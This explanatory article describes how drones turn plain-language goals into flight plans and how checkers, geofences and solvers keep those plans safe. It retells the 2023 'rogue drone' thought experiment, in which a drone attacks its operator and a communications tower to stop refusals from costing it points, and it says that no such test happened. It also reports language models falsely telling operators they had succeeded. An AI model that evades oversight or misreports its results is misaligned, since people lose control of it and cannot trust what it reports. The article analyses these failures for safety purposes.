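# Drones that choose targets and routes from goals stated in ordinary language: how they work and how to make them safe

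## How these drones differ from autopilots and scripted routes

Most drones are either steered by a person with a remote control or fly a route that someone drew on a map beforehand. A language-tasked drone receives a goal in ordinary words, such as "find the person in the red jacket near the car", and chooses its own steps, route and targets. Researchers have designed such systems for wildfire patrols and deliveries, and the American company Scout AI has demonstrated a military one called Fury.

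These aircraft can all look identical from outside. They differ in which software or person makes each decision, and in how late that decision can change.

### The layers of a drone's software

Engineers usually build drone software as a stack of layers. Each layer turns instructions from the layer above into more specific ones, and lower layers have to produce output more often. The rates below are rough and vary with the aircraft.

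The lowest layer, stabilisation, reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to hold the aircraft at the right angle, typically hundreds of times a second. Without it, a small multirotor can tip over within a moment. The next layer, path following, compares the aircraft's position with its intended path and commands small corrections to bank, climb or speed, perhaps ten to fifty times a second. Together, these two layers make up the autopilot, the software that keeps an aircraft stable and flies it to points or headings that someone else has set.

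Route planning supplies those points. It searches for a way around hills, buildings and closed airspace, which takes from a fraction of a second to about a minute, and runs again when something blocks the route. The mission planner, at the top level, turns a goal into an ordered list of tasks, such as searching the car park, then the footpath, then holding over anyone who matches and reporting. It might run once before take-off and again every few minutes, or whenever the camera detects something new.

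Some products combine several of the steps above in one piece of software. Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025) describes one called Advanced Vehicle Control Laws, which the company Shield AI flew on a jet-powered drone off California in August 2025. It translates high-level mission commands into flight-control inputs in real time.

These drones interpret ordinary language with a language model, a neural network trained on text that can turn an instruction into a plan or code. A large model often needs a second or more to answer, which is fast enough for mission planning but too slow for stabilisation, so designers tend to leave the autopilot unchanged and put the model above it. WS-DL's *Evolution of Language-Guided Control in UAV Systems* (2026), a post on a research group's blog, describes a typical arrangement. A general-purpose language model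 sends standard drone messages to ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, and a separate map service gives the model navigational information. The designers could swap one company's language model for another's without rebuilding the aircraft.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs actions for a robot, such as a short movement forward and to the left. It may do mission planning and route planning together, in which case there may be no written list of tasks to read. An autopilot can still keep the aircraft level. Onboard autonomy is a broader term for software on the aircraft that makes and changes plans in flight without a pilot. It may include either type of model, or neither.

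### One search under four arrangements

Suppose a rescue team wants to find the person in the red jacket. The table shows who or what makes each decision.

| Decision | Remote control | Autopilot | Scripted route | Onboard autonomy tasked in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look first | Pilot | Operator, one point at a time | The person who wrote the script | Mission planner |
| How to get there | Pilot | Autopilot flies straight to the operator's point | The script's waypoints | Route-planning software |
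| Who counts as a match | Pilot, from the video | Operator, from the video | Operator, or a detector that someone configured beforehand | Software, from the instruction and the camera images |
| What to do about a red jacket outside the search area | Pilot decides | Operator sets a new point | Nothing, unless the script has a rule for it | Software revises the plan, within its limits |
| How to stay level | Pilot, usually with stabilisation software | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

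The last two arrangements are easy to confuse because nobody steers in either. A scripted route is a list of waypoints and if-then rules that someone wrote before take-off. The rules can be quite elaborate, and an onlooker might mistake their effects for independent judgement. For example, they can send the drone home when its battery is low, or have it circle when a detector reports a person. The drone will never take a branch that is not in the script.

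### Where the plan comes from, and when it can change

A recent US Navy test shows that a highly automated drone can still be following a plan that people wrote. On 10 September 2026, the Navy tested software called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) at a sea range in California, using an MQ-20 Avenger, a large jet drone standing in for future autonomous aircraft. According to AVweb, human planners set the aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limits in the Navy's existing planning system, and CAMP translated the plan into a form the aircraft could execute. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, similarly reports that staff planned what to do and when, sent the plan to the aircraft and watched the aircraft carry it out.

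The manufacturer, General Atomics, claims more. In a press release published by Seapower, *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), it says that its autonomy software reasoned over the Navy's plan and adapted it in real time as the simulated battle developed. Because the company is describing its own product, its phrases about software understanding a commander's intent call for some skepticism. The claim is still plausible. When the project began, Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026) listed "AI decision thresholds" and rules of engagement among the things that planners would be able to configure, and planners would have little reason to set decision thresholds for an aircraft that makes no decisions.

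Who writes a flight plan and whether it can change during the flight are separate questions. If people write the plan and fix it before take-off, the drone flies an ordinary scripted route. People can also write a plan that software may revise in the air, as General Atomics says happened in September. If software writes the plan and a person freezes it before take-off, the drone still flies a scripted route. In a fully language-tasked drone, software writes the plan and keeps rewriting it during the flight.

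When reviewing a flight beforehand, whether the plan can change in the air matters more than who or what wrote it. If the plan is fixed, a reviewer can lay the waypoints over a map of terrain and airspace, compare the distance with the battery's range, and check the if-then rules one at a time. A machine-written plan is somewhat harder to review, because the reviewer did not choose the legs and has to work out why each one is there, but the whole plan is available to inspect. If software can rewrite the plan in flight, the review covers only the initial version.

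Before take-off, engineers can still examine how the planner behaves across a sample of situations, and the limits around it. The simplest limit is a geofence, a boundary in space that the aircraft must not cross. A constraint checker is conventional software that rejects a planned command if it breaks a stated limit, such as a waypoint beyond the geofence. A run-time monitor tracks the aircraft and switches control to a simpler, trusted controller when a limit is about to be broken. A fallback is the pre-agreed action after a failure, such as holding, returning, landing or ending the flight. Every operator has to plan for lost link, a failure of the radio connection between the aircraft and its operator. The main advantage of these safeguards is that engineers can test them without knowing what plan the drone will produce.

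Testing a planner on a sample of situations supports claims only about similar situations. An operator therefore has to state the operating conditions, meaning the terrain, weather, light, traffic and tasks for which the system has been tested and permitted to fly. The safety case is the written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Early trials in English

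Aircraft could take tasks in English more than twenty years ago. In June 2004 the crew of an F-15 fighter at Edwards Air Force Base in California sent commands such as "fly to Task Area B" to a T-33 jet trainer, which stood in for a drone. According to MIT News' *MIT team guides airplane remotely using spoken English*, two people sat in the T-33 in case of failure, while software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), running on laptops in both aircraft, controlled the jet. A language interface translated the command, a task scheduler turned it into jobs the aircraft could do, and a trajectory planner computed a path clear of known and newly detected threats. The planner used mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that handles either-or choices, such as whether to pass a zone on the left or the right, together with continuous quantities such as position and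 speed. It could compute the path in flight, and at one point the aircraft adjusted to a late change of mission.

By the test above, the T-33 already counted as an aircraft whose software makes and revises the route in the air. Craparo and Feron describe its language interface in detail in *Natural Language Processing in the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a conference paper from August 2004. They report typed input, whereas the university's press office wrote of speech. The paper is probably more reliable, since Feron was one of the project's lead investigators. In its sample exchange, an officer tells the aircraft to go to a named location using as little fuel as possible, search the area for threats and then wait. The aircraft replies with the name of the place it is heading for, so that the officer can catch a mistake.

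The software had a small vocabulary. It picked out names that it had on file, then combined them using finite-state machines, which are simple programs with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. This simplicity had a safety purpose. Craparo and Feron point out that engineers could prove the parsing algorithm correct, check the machines for formal properties and put an upper bound on the processing time. Nobody can offer a comparable proof for a modern language model. However, the proof could not show that the officer had named the right place, and Craparo and Feron acknowledge that their system could not handle emergencies or the unusual commands that come with them.

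An earlier version of the MIT software, which ran only in simulation, also checked commands against the aircraft's situation. It could parse an order to climb to ten thousand feet, and would query it if the aircraft was already at twelve thousand. This was a simple constraint checker, and it worked because the designers could list the relevant facts.

Drone interfaces relied on small vocabularies for a long time. The WS-DL blog describes a 2017 study in which people assembled a flight path from 12 fixed segments, using speech, hand gestures or a mouse with a menu. The mouse was much faster and much more accurate. This is unsurprising, since saying "left" or "spiral" saves no effort over clicking it. Language becomes more useful when one sentence replaces many clicks. In the blog's 2026 example, a user gives an instruction to search an area, and the language model selects a search algorithm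 suited to coverage or fuel economy. The blog presents this as something such a system can do, but gives no measured comparison with the mouse.

### NELV and its five levels

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes NELV, a system that makes cautious use of a language model. (LLM stands for large language model, UAV for unmanned aerial vehicle.) The pilot gives NELV a request such as "I would like to check all forests near Purdue University within 5 km." A small language model extracts the reference point, the kind of place to visit and the radius. If the pilot doesn't say how many aircraft there are, the system assumes one, and the pilot can correct this by adding that there are five, for example. A map service then supplies the locations of the forests.

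After that, conventional algorithms do the planning. The route planner chooses an order of places by minimising a total over all the legs of the journey:

α × (cost of the leg) − (1 − α) × (value of the place it reaches)

Here α is a number that sets how heavily cost weighs against value, and the route must also stay within limits such as fuel. The path planner then fills in waypoints with latitude, longitude and altitude. It minimises a different score:

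β₁ × (rule violations along the path) + β₂ × (cost of the path)

The first weight is much larger than the second, so breaking a rule is normally not worthwhile. A control platform adds the take-off and landing patterns, and the aircraft's autopilot flies the resulting route.

The pilot has to accept the text plan, then the route, then the path before the path goes to the control platform. This is human approval (often called "human in the loop"), where the system waits for a person to say yes before it acts. During the flight, a safety pilot watches the aircraft's position and condition and can intervene. This is human supervision (often called "human on the loop"), where the system acts unless a person stops it. One mission can use both, and a claim that a drone has "a human in the loop" means little unless you know which decision the human approves.

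The approvals matter a good deal in NELV because its path planner treats restricted airspace as a penalty in a score, and with some weights it can prefer a route that violates the restriction. In a delivery example, Yuan and colleagues set the weights to favour a short path over avoiding bad weather and restricted airspace. Another example, from New York to Los Angeles, assumes a cruising altitude of about 30,000 feet (roughly 9,100 metres), although the paper gives the chosen aircraft's ceiling as 4,000 metres. The language model played no part in setting the cruising altitude, but the example shows how a plan can look complete on a map and be impossible to fly. A constraint checker would easily catch this sort of error. NELV reports a computed plan for each mission but no measurements from a flight, so it provides evidence about planning and hardly any about flying.

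Yuan and colleagues also propose a scale for how much of the work passes to the language model.

| Level | Role of the language model | What it produces | What other software and people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parser | Start, destination and places of interest | Route, path and trajectory planning; safety pilot |
| 2 | Route planner | An ordered sequence of places | Path and trajectory planning; safety pilot |
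| 3 | Path planner | Detailed waypoints, including altitude | Take-off, landing and mission patterns; safety pilot |
| 4 | Executor | A complete trajectory that the aircraft can fly | Safety pilot |
| 5 | Autopilot | Actions during the flight, with explanations | A person steps in only when necessary |

They place their own system at Level 1 and argue that general-purpose models could not go further because nobody had trained them on drone-planning data. They name GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, so the judgement may be out of date. However, better general models do not automatically solve the shortage of drone data.

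Level 1 systems typically fail by omission, because the model extracts only the kinds of information that its designers listed in advance. If a pilot adds "this is an urgent medicine delivery", the model has no field for urgency, so the plan leaves it out. Likewise, an airport under a snowstorm stays in the route unless the route planner has weather data or a person removes the airport by hand. A pilot who reads the plan before accepting it has some chance of noticing these omissions. At higher levels, the model would fill such gaps with its own inferences, which would often be right but harder to audit when wrong.

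At Level 5, the language model makes the decisions that a qualified pilot would make and calls on other software to carry them out. It does not move the control surfaces itself, although the level's name may suggest that it does. After a bird strike, it would have to make sure the aircraft was stable, assess the damage, ask a person for help if necessary and warn other drones nearby. An ordinary autopilot would only steady the aircraft. The scale covers only drones that use a language model, so it does not measure autonomy in general. MIT's T-33 replanned its route in flight in 2004, but it has no place on the scale because it had no language model. NELV is at Level 1, even though it flies a plan that a pilot accepted beforehand and can edit during the flight.

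### Two meanings of "target"

In the forest example, Yuan and colleagues call the forests the "surveillance target". They use "target" broadly to mean the object of a mission, whether the drone is to find, inspect, follow or attack it. Military writers often use the word only for something that someone intends to hit, and "attack target" is a clearer term for that. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the same recognition software might be used for both. The difference matters because choosing the wrong attack target may kill somebody, while choosing the wrong forest wastes fuel.

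Machines were selecting attack targets long before people could give them instructions in ordinary language. The best-known example is the Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it attacks) made by the Israeli company IAI and in military use since the 1990s. People choose the area and launch the Harpy, which then searches for the types of radar signal it was built to recognise and dives on the source. No person selects the particular radar. Official definitions differ on whether this makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon.

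Engineers defined the Harpy's narrow target category in advance as a physical signal, and they could test how well the munition recognised it. With a drone that takes goals in ordinary language, an operator can make up a category on the spot, such as "the person in the red jacket near the car", and quite possibly nobody has ever tested the drone on it.

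## Turning a spoken or written goal into a flight plan

Before a drone can act on "find the person in the red jacket near the car", software has to turn the sentence into commands that the autopilot accepts, such as "climb to 10 metres". Most of the later safety checks cover only these commands, so they may not detect that the software has misread the sentence.

### One request to the model, then a fixed list

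In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) describe a system in which a language model produces the whole plan at once and conventional software carries it out. They built it for PX4, an open-source autopilot, and have so far run it only in simulation.

The model receives two messages. The first is the same for every mission and specifies the actions the drone can perform, the mission rules and the answer format. The software assembles the second for each request. It contains the user's instruction, the aircraft's state (position, flight mode and whether the motors are armed) and a description of the scene, with a short history of both.

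The scene description starts with the camera. A detector finds a car, for example, in the image, and a depth sensor measures how far away it is. Simple geometry then gives the car's position:

sideways distance = depth × (pixels from the image centre) ÷ (focal length in pixels)

If the car is 20 metres ahead and appears 100 pixels to the right of the image's centre, and the focal length is 500 pixels, the car is 4 metres to the right. The software does the same for height and converts the result into a position in space. It flags any object whose depth reading is unreliable, so the planner can avoid acting on it.

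The model returns a short explanation followed by an ordered list of actions. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the list is takeoff(5), then forward(3). The list can contain only actions from a fixed set. If the model's answer doesn't fit the required format, the software rejects the plan and either stops or has the model generate another, up to a retry limit.

Next comes the constraint checker, which tests each movement before the autopilot receives it. PEACE enforces a permitted band of altitudes and a horizontal geofence around the take-off point. If an action would cross the geofence, the checker cancels it and reports the failure, and the model may then write a new plan. If an altitude is out of range, the checker changes it to the nearest permitted value. (Uysal and colleagues also list altitude breaches among the rejected actions, so the behaviour may vary.)

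Changing a number that exceeds a limit is convenient, but rejecting it would often be safer. Suppose a user asks for 60 metres to clear a 50-metre mast, and the limit is 40. The corrected command obeys the limit but sends the drone towards the mast 10 metres below its top.

Once the plan has passed, PEACE calls the model again only if an action fails. This keeps the slow and sometimes unreliable model out of the flight itself, and leaves a log that lets an investigator compare the plan with what happened. But the plan can become outdated. If the person in the red jacket walks away after the model has produced the plan, the drone flies to where they were, and since no action has failed, PEACE doesn't request a new plan. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding a faster, camera-driven model for scenes that change.

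They tried PEACE on 108 written instructions:

| Kind of instruction | Number |
|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | 12 |
| Movement relative to the drone | 12 |
| Altitude and attitude | 12 |
| Flying to waypoints | 13 |
| Flying geometric shapes | 13 |
| Finding and locating objects | 12 |
| Flying to a described object | 13 |
| Missions with several steps | 13 |
| Attempts to break a safety limit | 8 |

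They give no success rate for any of these groups, but they report that plans were most reliable when the instruction contained the numbers the action needed, as in "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3". Shapes came out correctly when the user stated the shape and the length of its sides. Whether a search succeeded depended on the detector, and in missions with several steps an unnoticed failure could spoil every later step.

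The instructions could refer only to people, cars, benches, traffic lights and fire hydrants, so they could mention a person but not a red jacket. PEACE illustrates well how to separate a language model from an autopilot. Its tests give a rough idea of which instructions are hard, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often the system would work.

### Letting the model command the drone step by step

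The alternative is to keep the model involved throughout the flight. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) presents DroneServer, which offers 98 drone actions to any language model that can use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The model requests an action, receives the result and requests the next one. The paper first appeared as a preprint in January 2026, and a later version added flights from August.

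This arrangement lets the model respond to setbacks. In simulated flights with the ArduPilot autopilot, 67 ordinary missions included at least one rejected or failed command, and the models still completed 46 of them. The arrangement also gives the model many more chances to make mistakes, so Ramos Silva and Burke treat its commands as untrusted. Before executing a request, the server checks who sent it, whether the aircraft is in a suitable state, whether the numbers are in range and whether the destination is inside the geofence. Dangerous actions also need a second, confirming request. The checks take a median of 0.12 milliseconds, so they add little delay.

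In one test, Ramos Silva and Burke told eleven model configurations to fly a drone 50 kilometres north, far beyond the geofence. In 110 simulated trials, the models declined 48 times and sent the command 62 times. The server blocked all 62 commands, and no aircraft left the permitted zone. This is strong evidence that a conventional checker can enforce a simple limit when the model doesn't, though a violation this large was easy to detect.

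The models were less dependable at doing what the user asked. Of 1,037 scored trials, nearly all simulated, 123 failed. The model told the operator it had succeeded in 62 of those failures, although in 30 of the 62 it was repeating an incorrect message from the server. In the most common fault, which occurred in 20 trials, the server reported "success" when the aircraft accepted a movement command, and the model issued its next command before the aircraft had arrived.

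The drone did not reliably follow even a simple instruction about duration. Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of "about ten seconds" in 110 simulated flights, and the drone hovered for between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds. Only 26 flights came within two seconds of the request. The models had no clock and no command for waiting, so they filled the time by requesting more readings. All 110 flights passed because the scoring tested altitude and landing but not the requested duration.

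Long missions were harder still. Three of nine scored trials passed when a model supervised a survey lasting more than ten minutes. A 37.8-minute flight, started by a script and tracked by the server, finished even though the controlling program disappeared for four minutes. A designer who wants a model to supervise missions should probably still store the plan and its progress outside the model.

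Ramos Silva and Burke also flew real quadcopters in a netted cage, with a safety pilot ready to take over. They gave language models from five companies a new task: take off, roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, move one metre and land. All ten pairings of model and aircraft eventually succeeded, across twenty attempts. In simulation, a fixed script with no language model passed all eight of the standard missions it could run, but a language model lets users ask for tasks nobody has scripted.

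### Writing the goal as a formula

PEACE and DroneServer use a language model to choose the actions. A more cautious design uses the model only to translate the goal into signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. A conventional solver then finds the path.

The notation combines conditions on quantities that software can measure, such as distance or speed, with operators for time. G[a,b] means a condition holds at every moment between a and b seconds. F[a,b] means it holds at least once in that period. An "until" operator expresses rules such as staying out of an air corridor until the drone has visited an authorisation area.

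Take the instruction "always stay 50 m from the no-fly zone, and reach A within 600 seconds". In signal temporal logic it becomes:

G[0,T] (d ≥ 50) ∧ F[0,600] (inside A)

Here d is the distance to the no-fly zone in metres, T is the length of the planned flight in seconds, and ∧ means "and". "Always" in the original sentence sets no end time, so somebody has to choose T to write the formula.

Each formula also gives a flight a score, called robustness, that measures how comfortably the flight satisfies it. "Always" takes the score of the worst moment, "at least once" takes the best, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. If the drone's closest approach to the zone is 62 metres, the first part scores 12. If it gets 5 metres inside the edge of A, the second part scores 5, so the whole flight scores 5. A closest approach of 45 metres would score −5, and a negative score means the flight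 breaks the formula.

### How a solver finds the path

Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, hand the formula to a mixed-integer linear program, the same kind of optimisation that planned the route of MIT's T-33 in 2004. The program divides the flight into short steps of length Δt and links each step to the next by a simple model of motion:

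new position = position + velocity × Δt + ½ × acceleration × Δt²

new velocity = velocity + acceleration × Δt

Speed and acceleration must stay within the aircraft's limits. The solver needs the conditions as linear inequalities. For a rectangular no-fly zone, a designer can enlarge the rectangle by 50 metres on every side and require the drone to be west, east, south or north of the enlarged rectangle.

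An "or" is awkward for an optimiser, so the program gives each condition at each step a switch, z, which can be 0 or 1:

(amount by which the condition holds) + (1 − z) × M ≥ γ

M is a very large number and γ is a nonnegative safety margin. When z is 1, the term with M vanishes and the condition must hold with at least γ to spare. When z is 0, M is large enough to make the inequality true whatever the drone does. For the drone to stay clear of the zone, at every step the switch for at least one of the four directions must be 1. For it to reach A, the switch for "inside A" must be 1 at at least one step in the first 600 seconds. The solver looks for a path that makes γ large without wasting control effort.

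Any path the planner returns satisfies the formula if the map and the model of motion are accurate. The guarantee applies only at each time step, not between steps. A drone flying at 5 metres a second, with one step a second, could cut across the square corner of a forbidden area while moving between two permitted points, passing up to 2.5 metres inside the corner. That hardly matters with a 50-metre margin, but it would matter if the drone were flying beside a wall.

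### Relaxing the task when no path exists

Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint. Suppose the shortest route to A that stays at least 50 metres from the zone is 3,200 metres long, and the drone's top speed is 5 metres a second. The drone can cover at most 3,000 metres in the 600 seconds allowed. The solver reports that there is no solution and identifies a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold, which here includes the deadline, the clearance and the top speed.

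Ping and colleagues published a repair method in March 2026 that uses a language model to choose which part of the task to relax. The model receives the original sentence, the formula and a description of the conflict. For each conflict, it may relax either the timing or the condition itself, for example by accepting a point slightly outside A. It cannot relax obstacles or no-fly zones, because the software never offers them as options. The solver sets the size of the change, with a penalty that keeps it small, and then plans again with the revised formula. In the example, the deadline would move to a little over 640 seconds, because the drone needs a few seconds to reach full speed, and the 50 metres would not change.

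Ping and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation with a drone that had to reach a goal within 20 seconds while avoiding an obstacle directly in its way. The repair extended the deadline to 30 seconds, and the drone flew around the obstacle. They also simulated two tasks that needed no repair. All three tasks took place in a flat area 100 metres square.

This division is sensible, but it depends on someone labelling the limits correctly. A deadline is normally part of the task, but for a drone carrying a defibrillator it may be the most important safety requirement of the flight. Because the repair runs automatically, an operator ought to approve the new deadline before take-off.

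Ping and colleagues trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, to translate sentences into formulas, using 20,000 example pairs. On 4,000 further pairs, it produced exactly the right formula 98.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the same model without the training. Some of the gain came from including worked reasoning in the training examples and then using reinforcement learning. (They put that part at 5.8 percentage points, but the figures in their table differ by 4.7.) The model still got about 80 formulas wrong, and the test used synthetic sentences rather than requests from working pilots. A wrong formula can also be solvable, in which case the solver gives no warning.

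They also report one real flight, in which a DJI Matrice 300 RTK, a commercial quadcopter, had 60 seconds to search three outdoor areas while avoiding five no-fly zones. Computers on the ground did the translation and planning. The drone finished in time, stayed out of the zones and detected a person awaiting rescue in one of the areas. This shows that the parts work together, but one flight is too few to tell how often they would.

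### Four ways for an instruction to go wrong

The same example sentence can fail in several ways before takeoff. The table is for a checker that gets its limits only from the converted instruction.

| Error | Example | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard speech | The software hears "fifteen metres" instead of "fifty" | Enforces 15 metres |
| Ambiguous words | Two landing pads share the name A | Accepts a route to either |
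| Unstated limit | Nobody mentions the school playground on the way | Accepts a route over the playground |
| Valid plan for the wrong goal | The user wants someone at A to receive a parcel, but says only "reach A" | Accepts a flight that reaches A and leaves with the parcel |

A constraint checker can catch a misheard number if its limits don't come from the spoken instruction. For example, if an engineer has already used an official airspace map to set a 50-metre clearance around a restricted zone, the checker will reject a plan that passes 20 metres from it, even if the speech software got the number wrong. Reading the plan back to the user also helps. None of the experiments in this section measured mishearing, because they all used written instructions.

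The checker can remove some ambiguity. If one of the two landing pads lies inside a no-fly zone, it will rule that one out. Units and reference points can also be ambiguous, and they cause errors after the language model has finished. "Twenty metres" might mean above sea level, above the take-off point or above the ground below. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their own code had mixed up such references five times, turning "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground.

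A checker can't catch the last two errors in the table. An unstated limit isn't on its list, so it can't compare the plan with that limit. Designers can reduce the problem by adding limits that apply to every flight, such as a battery reserve or a minimum distance from people, but they have to think of each one in advance. PEACE's checker, for instance, covers altitude and the geofence but not people under the drone.

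A plan can satisfy every limit on the list and still pursue the wrong goal. Two formulas from Ping and colleagues allowed such plans. In simulation, one instruction told the drone to visit either of two intermediate points on the way to its goal. The formula required a visit to one of the points and a visit to the goal, but it let the drone go to the goal first. In the real flight, "search" became a requirement to enter each area at least once, which the drone could have met by clipping a corner of each area. The simulated drone visited the points in the intended order and the real one found somebody, but the formulas didn't guarantee either result.

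DroneServer can refuse a command that its designers have described as unsafe, but Ramos Silva and Burke concede that it can't guarantee the model is doing what the user meant. They also warn that misleading text from an outside source can corrupt a plan.

### What vague wording costs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, measured the problem of vague instructions. They used OpenFly-Agent, a neural network that steers a simulated drone from camera images and an instruction. Its developers had trained it on detailed directions, such as to turn right and fly 30 metres to a grey building with a flat roof, but people are more likely to write "Fly toward the building ahead."

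Sixteen people wrote their own instructions for 203 simulated flights, while the routes, starting positions and neural network stayed the same. A flight succeeded if it ended within 20 metres of the goal. The success rate was 31.03% with the detailed directions and 11.33% with the instructions these people wrote.

Chen and colleagues then trained a translator, TGIT, to turn a vague instruction into a detailed one before the navigator receives it. They gathered 100 cases in which the navigator had succeeded with the detailed directions but failed with a version that a language model had shortened. Since only the wording differed, the wording was probably to blame. In each training round the translator took 20 of these cases and proposed three rewrites of each. The navigator flew all of them in simulation, and each flight received a score:

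score = 0.5 × success + 0.3 × path efficiency + 0.2 × e^(−0.1 × d)

Success is 1 or 0, and d is the final distance from the goal divided by the length of the reference route. Training then pushed the translator towards the wording that had produced the better flights.

| Instructions for the 203 flights | Success without TGIT | Success with TGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed originals | 31.03% | Not tested |
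| Shortened by a language model | 15.27% | 37.93% |
| Written by people | 11.33% | 32.51% |

The headline result of 37.93% comes from machine-shortened instructions, but the 32.51% for human wording is more relevant to an operator. Chen and colleagues call the test with human wording "unmeasured" in their discussion, although their results table includes it. Both figures come from the scene that supplied the training cases. In scenes new to the navigator, TGIT raised success on shortened instructions from 4.95% to 20.79%. With another navigator, AirVLN-Agent, every flight in new scenes failed with or without TGIT, because better wording can't make up for a skill the navigator lacks.

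TGIT nearly tripled the success rate on human instructions, but about two thirds of the flights still failed. The training also has a safety drawback, because it rewards any wording that gets this particular navigator to its destination, even if the wording describes the scene inaccurately. If there are two buildings ahead, TGIT has to produce a detailed command when it would be better to ask the user which building they meant. That command may look precise but include details the user never gave.

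### The "rogue drone" of 2023

A widely repeated story about a drone that killed its operator illustrates the danger of a badly specified goal. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone killed the operator. After further training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

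No such test took place, though many news outlets reported one. Hamilton later told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force denied running the simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how any actual drone has behaved or how likely such behaviour is.

The reasoning behind the thought experiment is still sound. If the score counts only destroyed missile sites, every refusal loses the drone points, and anything that prevents refusals raises its score. Penalising an attack on the operator does not stop the drone from attacking the tower. The imaginary drone also learned by trial and error from points, whereas a planner like PEACE picks from a short list of permitted actions. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the planner cannot choose an action that the designers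 failed to think of.

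## Choosing a route around terrain, weather and obstacles

Once software has turned "find the person in the red jacket near the car" into a place to search, it must choose a route there. A straight line may cross a hill, a storm or closed airspace, and even a clear one may use more battery power than the drone can spare. Engineers usually treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the software looks for the best-scoring route that stays within a set of limits.

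### Costs and limits

The cost is often a weighted sum:

cost = a × time + b × energy + c × risk

The weights a, b and c set how much of one quantity the operator will trade for another. Risk is the hardest to measure. A crude measure multiplies the number of people under the drone by the seconds it spends above them. Suppose a direct route takes 400 seconds, 20 of them over a playground with 50 children, and a detour that avoids the playground takes 460 seconds. The direct route adds up to 1,000 person-seconds of exposure. If the planner counts each person-second as 0.1 seconds of delay, the direct route scores 500 and the planner chooses the detour, which has the lower score of 460. At 0.05, the direct route scores 450 and the planner sends the drone over the children. Setting that weight is therefore a safety decision, even if it looks like a technical setting.

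Limits are conditions that the planner may not trade away:

- The drone stays at least a fixed height above the ground along the whole route.
- No turn is tighter than the aircraft can fly.
- The drone lands with a stated reserve in the battery.
- The route never enters airspace while it is closed.

NELV, which can draw on weather and population data, treats the last of these as a cost instead.

The turning limit matters most for drones with wings. In a level turn,

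radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan φ)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. At 15 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 40 metres. At 30 m/s it is about 160 metres. If a planner draws a sharp corner around a hillside, a fast aircraft will swing wide of the corner and may hit the next hill. A multirotor can stop and turn on the spot, so its planner limits acceleration instead.

To find the lowest-cost route, many planners divide space into small cells and run a search called A* ("A star"). It repeatedly extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and straight-line distance left to the goal. Other planners grow a tree of paths towards random points. *SPOT* (2026) describes a common next step, in which software surrounds each segment of the rough path with a block of free space. The overlapping blocks form a safe flight corridor, and an optimiser draws a smooth path inside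 it. According to *SPOT*, most of the leading corridor methods still assume that obstacles don't move.

### What the planner knows, and how old it is

A route that meets every limit when checked against the map can still break one in flight, because the map may be out of date or too coarse.

| Input | What it contains | How it can be stale or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation map | Ground height at points on a grid, often about 30 metres apart | Can be decades old; misses new masts and cranes; may or may not include trees and roofs |
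| Weather forecast | Wind, rain and temperature, usually at points several kilometres apart | Hours old by the time of the flight; misses gusts and the wind around buildings |
| Airspace notices | Closed areas, with their heights and times | A new closure can start during the flight |
| Onboard sensors | Distances to nearby objects, from cameras or lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) | A fraction of a second old, but blind beyond their range and behind obstacles |
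| Battery estimate | Energy left | Less reliable when the battery is cold or worn |

One widely used elevation map comes from a space shuttle flight in February 2000. It shows mountains accurately enough, but a drone flying 30 metres above the ground can't rely on it to avoid a mast. A common solution is to plan the broad route from the map and correct it in flight using sensors. AVweb's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* reports a large-scale example from 19 November 2026, when a converted Black Hawk helicopter in Tennessee followed the terrain at 300 feet (about 90 metres) above the ground. The helicopter used a long-range lidar to detect obstacles and adjust its path, and it checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards.

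A drone's sensor range limits how fast it can safely fly. A drone at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres to stop, and if its software takes half a second to react, it covers another 7.5 metres first. It therefore has to detect a wall at least 30 metres away, compared with 5 metres if it flies at 5 m/s.

Some inputs go out of date faster than others, so designers have the software update different parts of the plan at different rates. It might replan the whole route when a new forecast or closure arrives, recheck the battery every few seconds, and replan the next few metres many times a second.

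Sometimes a change leaves no route that stays within every limit. In 2025 two Starship rockets exploded over busy airspace, and US regulators closed areas to aircraft with little or no warning. Salon's *We're too close to the debris* (2026), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that one airliner with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel, and its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to reach an airport.

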